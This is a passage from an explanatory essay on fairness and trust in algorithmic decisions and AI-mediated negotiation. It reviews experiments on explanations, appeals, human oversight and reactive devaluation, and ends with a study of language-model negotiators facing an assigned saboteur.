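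Tessler and colleagues see an advantage in an explicit rule, because anyone can inspect it and a group can change it to give minorities more weight. The parties should agree on the rule before they submit any views. Zaghouani similarly proposes that, for a system that balances several goals, such as support and diversity, facilitators and representatives of the participants sign a document limiting the weight of each goal.

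The parties could also recount the same rankings under several rules. If one draft wins under every rule they consider reasonable, they don't need to argue about which rule to use. When Low and colleagues replaced the Schulze method with another way of combining rankings, the quality of the resulting statements hardly changed.

However, a rule can only select from the drafts the mediator wrote. The 2024 version of the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism to make its candidates represent the range of opinions, and only avoided exact duplicates. If all 16 drafts of the river treaty left out the spring release, the cooperative could correct its predicted ranking but still couldn't vote for a draft that included the release. Agents on the HABERMOLT website can add their own candidate statements, and parties to a negotiation should be able to do the same.

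## What experiments show about trust between parties

Supporters of logs and appeals often expect them to make people more willing to accept results they dislike. For the housing applicant, the expected chain is:

1. She sees how the agency reached its refusal.
2. She gets a chance to object.
3. She judges the procedure fair.
4. She accepts the refusal if the reviewer upholds it.

The last two steps come from procedural justice theory, which the psychologist Tom Tyler and others developed by studying human authorities such as police and judges. According to the theory, people judge an authority by how it treats them as well as by what they get from it. Abiri summarises Tyler's research as showing that people more readily accept even decisions that go against them when they get understandable explanations that signal neutrality, respect and a chance to be heard.

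Tyler's best-known evidence comes from interviews with Chicago residents about their encounters with police and courts. Interviews leave some doubt about cause and effect, because people who already trust the police may remember an encounter as fairer than it was. Researchers can remove that doubt with an experiment in which they randomly assign who gets an explanation or an appeal.

*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between distributive justice, which concerns the outcome; procedural justice, which concerns the process; and interactional justice, which concerns respectful treatment and adequate explanation. An applicant could think an agency explained itself well and still think its process was unfair. Most experiments on AI measure these judgments without requiring anyone to accept a bad result.

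### A rejected loan application

Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations, human oversight and appeals make a process seem fairer. They had 267 people read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected with the help of an algorithm. They varied four things at random, which gave 24 versions of the story:

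- Kim got no explanation, or learned how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result.
- The process was fully automated, or a bank employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence.
- Kim could not appeal, could object and add information for the same system to reconsider, or could have a new person decide afresh.
- The loan was for a house or a holiday.

Appeals raised ratings of procedural fairness, accounting for about 14% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The effects of the two appeals did not differ significantly. Explanations raised ratings of how well the bank had informed Kim, accounting for 22% of the variation in those ratings, calculated the same way.

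Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight affected procedural fairness. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one.

Part of the gain in procedural fairness from appeals is nearly automatic, because one of the seven questions averaged into the score was, in effect, whether Kim could get the decision corrected. Appeals had by far their largest effect on that question. They also improved ratings of Kim's voice in the process, but these stayed negative. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could object and add information, and −0.65 when a new person would decide. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed below zero.

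The experiment showed no sign that an appeal seems more valuable to someone who also gets an explanation, even though the explanation reveals what to contest. But the participants only had to rate the process, and half of them finished the whole study in under eight minutes. Someone who had to write Kim's appeal might have valued the explanation more.

The participants also had no loan of their own at stake, and nobody asked them whether Kim should accept the rejection. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people judge a decision to be fairer when there is a chance to object to it, but it did not test whether judging a decision fair leads people to accept it.

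### When a human makes the decision

A later experiment did find that people respond to human involvement. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), 223 people read about a city that used AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. In some versions, the AI decided whether to send the owner a warning. In others, the AI flagged the property, and a civil servant evaluated its output and decided whether to send the warning.

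Participants rated the process with a civil servant as more able and more benevolent. The difference accounted for 32% of the variation in ability ratings and 18% in benevolence ratings. But average benevolence rose only from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, so participants still tended to think the decision-maker did not care about them. They also rated the process with a civil servant as fairer overall, by about 1.25 points on the same scale. Whether the AI used fixed rules or probabilities made no clear difference to perceived integrity.

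Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the two experiments had different results because the human played a different role in each. The bank employee supervised the algorithm and stepped in only when its confidence was low, while the civil servant made every final decision. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in their subject and in what they measured, so confirming it would take an experiment that varied only the human's role.

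If the explanation is right, an agency can gain trust by stating that an official makes the final decision. The participants could not check how carefully the civil servant worked. A letter truthfully naming officer 417 as the decision-maker might reassure the housing applicant just as much, although the officer spent four minutes on her case and never opened her payslips.

### What people want from an appeal

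Interviews can show what the ratings miss. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. Each read a fictional letter from their city saying they had rented out their home illegally and could face a penalty of up to €21,750. They could object by phone within six weeks.

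Every participant first wanted to know why the city had singled them out. An information sheet listed how much each factor had added to the risk score, for example 3.87 for the street code. One participant complained that they could not tell from such numbers what they had done wrong, and asked the city to "just give me that reasoning". Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision so they could tell whether they had broken it.

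Fewer people wanted to know how the AI worked. Those who knew little about AI mostly thought the information would not help them appeal, while those who knew more asked about the data, bias and how the city had developed the system. Some participants began to question the system itself when they imagined that they had never rented out the home, since it is hard to prove that no tourists ever stayed, whereas a person with a licence can send a copy.

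Participants also wanted to talk to an official, get help from the city and from others in the same position, and know who was responsible for mistakes. This may help explain why Kim's appeals did so little to increase perceived voice, since both let Kim ask for another decision without offering a conversation. With 21 volunteers, the interviews can suggest such reasons but cannot show how common they are.

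### Transparency in government decisions

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared two forms of transparency, accessibility (outsiders can inspect the algorithm) and explainability (people can learn why it produced a result). One experiment concerned a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and the other concerned a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more.

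Explanations affected trust more than access did, and some of that trust extended to the human decision-maker. The effects differed between the two situations, so a result about visas may not hold for fraud investigations.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*. Explanations again increased trust, but this time access to the algorithm mattered too. FORRT's entry for *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* in an atlas of replications records the outcome as mixed. The original study is probably not enough reason for an agency to conclude that publishing its algorithm does nothing for trust. Access also lets an expert find faults on behalf of thousands of people who would never read the code.

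*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments suggesting that people trust a recommendation more when they see the government making an effort to explain it, whatever kind of explanation it gives. This finding is more useful to an agency that wants trust than to the housing applicant, who needs an explanation that mentions the March payslip.

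Explanations also have a limited effect on acceptance. In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) surveyed representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six systems in areas such as health, finance and public services. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to delegate decisions to the systems, but their concerns persisted, especially about privacy. Willingness to delegate is closer to acceptance than a fairness rating is, but respondents were still answering questions about hypothetical decisions.

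### Confidence without accuracy

Staff of the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, and two academics ran an experiment that measured what people did as well as how they felt. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, showed 8,860 UK adults five imaginary credit applications and the decision on each. Three of the five decisions were wrong. Participants chose whether to accept or challenge each decision, and earned money for choosing correctly.

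Each participant got one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had not used. Another showed only the factors the algorithm had used and how important each was. A third combined these two, and the last added the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows the share of correct answers with the data list, and how many percentage points higher or lower the share was with each of the other explanations.

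| | Data list | Factors used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal that relied too much on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant factor | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident of being able to challenge a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about the algorithm's workings felt more confident and did worse overall. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information may make the error harder to notice, or that a stated rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether the rule is sensible. The design may also have contributed, because an explanation that lists only the factors an algorithm used leaves out the one it should have used.

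The last kind of error shows why acceptance is a poor measure of success. With the data list, 49% of people accepted the refusal that ignored a relevant factor, compared with about 69% with the rule. A survey of acceptance alone would therefore have made the rule look like an improvement.

The overall result depends on the mix of errors. Showing the factors would have helped slightly at an agency whose mistakes are mostly wrong data, such as the care-home applicant's missing job. The other two wrong refusals were also matters of judgment, because Belton and colleagues counted a decision as wrong when it disagreed with their predictions of missed payments. One of the people refused earned £180,000 a year but had a debt collection account, and a cautious lender might defend that refusal.

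### Trust that nobody has earned

An explanation can increase trust even if nobody reads it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, showed that people who merely believe they can get an explanation may feel that they understand an algorithm, which can lead them to rely on it without good reason. A "How we decided" link in a refusal letter might therefore reassure applicants who never click it, whether or not the linked explanation is useful.

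A chance to speak can have a similar effect. In an experiment published in 1990, Lind, Kanfer and Earley let some people give their opinion on a work goal only after the experimenter had set it. These people still rated the procedure fairer than people who had no say did, although those who spoke before the decision rated it fairest. Being heard has some value in itself, since it shows respect. But an agency could exploit the effect by offering an appeal that never changes anything. In the loan experiment nobody used Kim's appeal, so a sham appeal described in the same words would have received the same ratings.

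Researchers can distinguish justified trust from mere assent only by varying whether the decision is right. For example, if an AI system wrote an agency's refusal letters, they could test whether the letters inform people, making them more willing to accept correct refusals and less willing to accept wrong ones, or persuade them to accept both. Researchers could test appeals in the same way, using case files with known answers.

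By this standard, disclosure can be useful even when it lowers trust, because it can lead people to question a bad process. Yurrita and colleagues cite earlier work by Schoeffer and colleagues, in which explanations of a result made people feel better informed but also led them to question how the process worked.

Suppose the housing agency refuses 100 people with irregular pay, 30 of them wrongly. At first most of them trust the agency, and only 10 appeal, including three of the 30 wrongly refused. Then the agency publishes its error rate for irregular pay and shows everyone the income figure it used. Trust collapses, and 50 people appeal, including 25 of the 30. If the reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the agency corrects 25 mistakes instead of three, but it also has to handle 18 more appeals from people it had rightly refused.

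### Offers from an opponent

The people in these experiments were judging an institution. Negotiators must also judge each other, and they may value a proposal less because an adversary offered it. Psychologists call this *reactive devaluation*.

In the 1980s, Lee Ross and colleagues asked Americans about a plan for nuclear disarmament. When told the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it favoured the United States or was even-handed. The figure was 80% when they were told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they were told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

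Maoz, Ward, Katz and Ross found the same effect in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in 2002. They showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan written by the Israeli side. Participants rated the same terms lower if they believed the Palestinians had written them than if they believed their own government had.

Some of this suspicion can be reasonable. Suppose the downstream province knows only that a clause is equally likely to help or harm it. If its neighbour would propose 60% of the harmful clauses and 30% of the helpful ones, the probability that a clause from the neighbour helps is:

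0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60) = 1/3

Who wrote the clause should matter much less once the province has worked out how the clause would affect its water supply. A shared river model could help with that.

An AI mediator might avoid some of the discount by making proposals as a third party, as the unnamed analysts did, but only if both sides believed it was neutral. If the upstream province paid for the mediator, its neighbour might treat every draft as an upstream proposal. A direct test would give people on both sides the same draft and vary only its supposed author, which could be their own government, the other government, a human mediator, an AI mediator that both sides chose or one that a single side supplied. The experiments on AI mediators described earlier did not isolate this effect, because they compared texts or mediators that also differed in other ways.

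Reactive devaluation also creates a problem for traceability. If a trace links the spring water release to a submission from the other side, a party may like the clause less even though its content is the same. The parties could agree to rate each clause before opening its trace. They could still check for manipulation afterwards, and comparing the first ratings with their later views would show how much knowing the source had changed their minds. Anonymous answers and votes, like those of the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, may also reduce the problem.

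### Knowing whom to trust

Even accurate information about who deserves trust may not produce an agreement. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, using language models that negotiated on behalf of invented organisations.

Five parties bargained over a project with five issues, such as its budget and location, and four options for each issue, making 4⁵ = 1,024 possible deals. Each party had its own private scores for the options and a minimum total it needed. The parties took turns proposing a deal, for up to 15 rounds, and a deal passed if four of the five accepted it. One party secretly wanted the talks to fail.

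The same parties played 20 games in a row. After each game, every model gave each of the others a trust score from 0 to 1 and carried only these scores into the next game. In some runs, the models got only the scores and a general definition of trust. In others, they also got instructions on how to use the scores when proposing and voting.

The models were good at spotting the saboteur. In the main set of games, they gave it the lowest trust score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. The next table shows how often two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, reached a deal. The ranges cover three ways of calculating the trust scores. Hard bargainers were honest parties that held out for more than their minimum.

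| Model and group | No scores | Scores only | Scores and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% |

Sarker and colleagues found that scores alone never raised the rate of agreement significantly. Adding instructions raised Grok's rate by as much as 23 percentage points, but only when the scores were informative. With random scores, there was no significant gain. The researchers also gave Grok the scores it had formed without instructions, then added the instructions. With one hard bargainer, this raised agreement by 16.5–30.5 percentage points over the scores alone, so most of the improvement came from using the scores differently rather than from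 better scores.

Every game had at least one deal that met all four honest parties' minimums and could pass without the saboteur. The models often failed to reach such a deal because an honest party held out for more. In one case, a model trusted the proposer but rejected a deal worth 77 points to try for one worth 92. In another, a model assumed that a party it distrusted would vote no, and concluded that its own vote could not change the outcome.

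The first of these mistakes has a parallel in the river talks. A trustworthy log from the AI mediator removes one reason for the downstream province to refuse an offer, but the province could trust the log completely and still reject 45% of the water because it hopes for 50%.

These results are weak evidence about people, though. The two models responded very differently to the same kind of help, so it is unclear which of them a human negotiator would resemble, if either. A paragraph of instructions changed Grok's behaviour far more than it would probably change an experienced diplomat's. The models retained only a few numbers from earlier games, whereas people remember particular insults and favours. The models also didn't risk losing water or have to answer to voters. Sarker and colleagues tested other models too, but some accepted deals below their own minimum and others agreed almost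 every time even without trust scores. The experiment is more useful to anyone planning to have AI agents negotiate for them, since it shows that an agent may identify a saboteur and still fail to make a deal without one.
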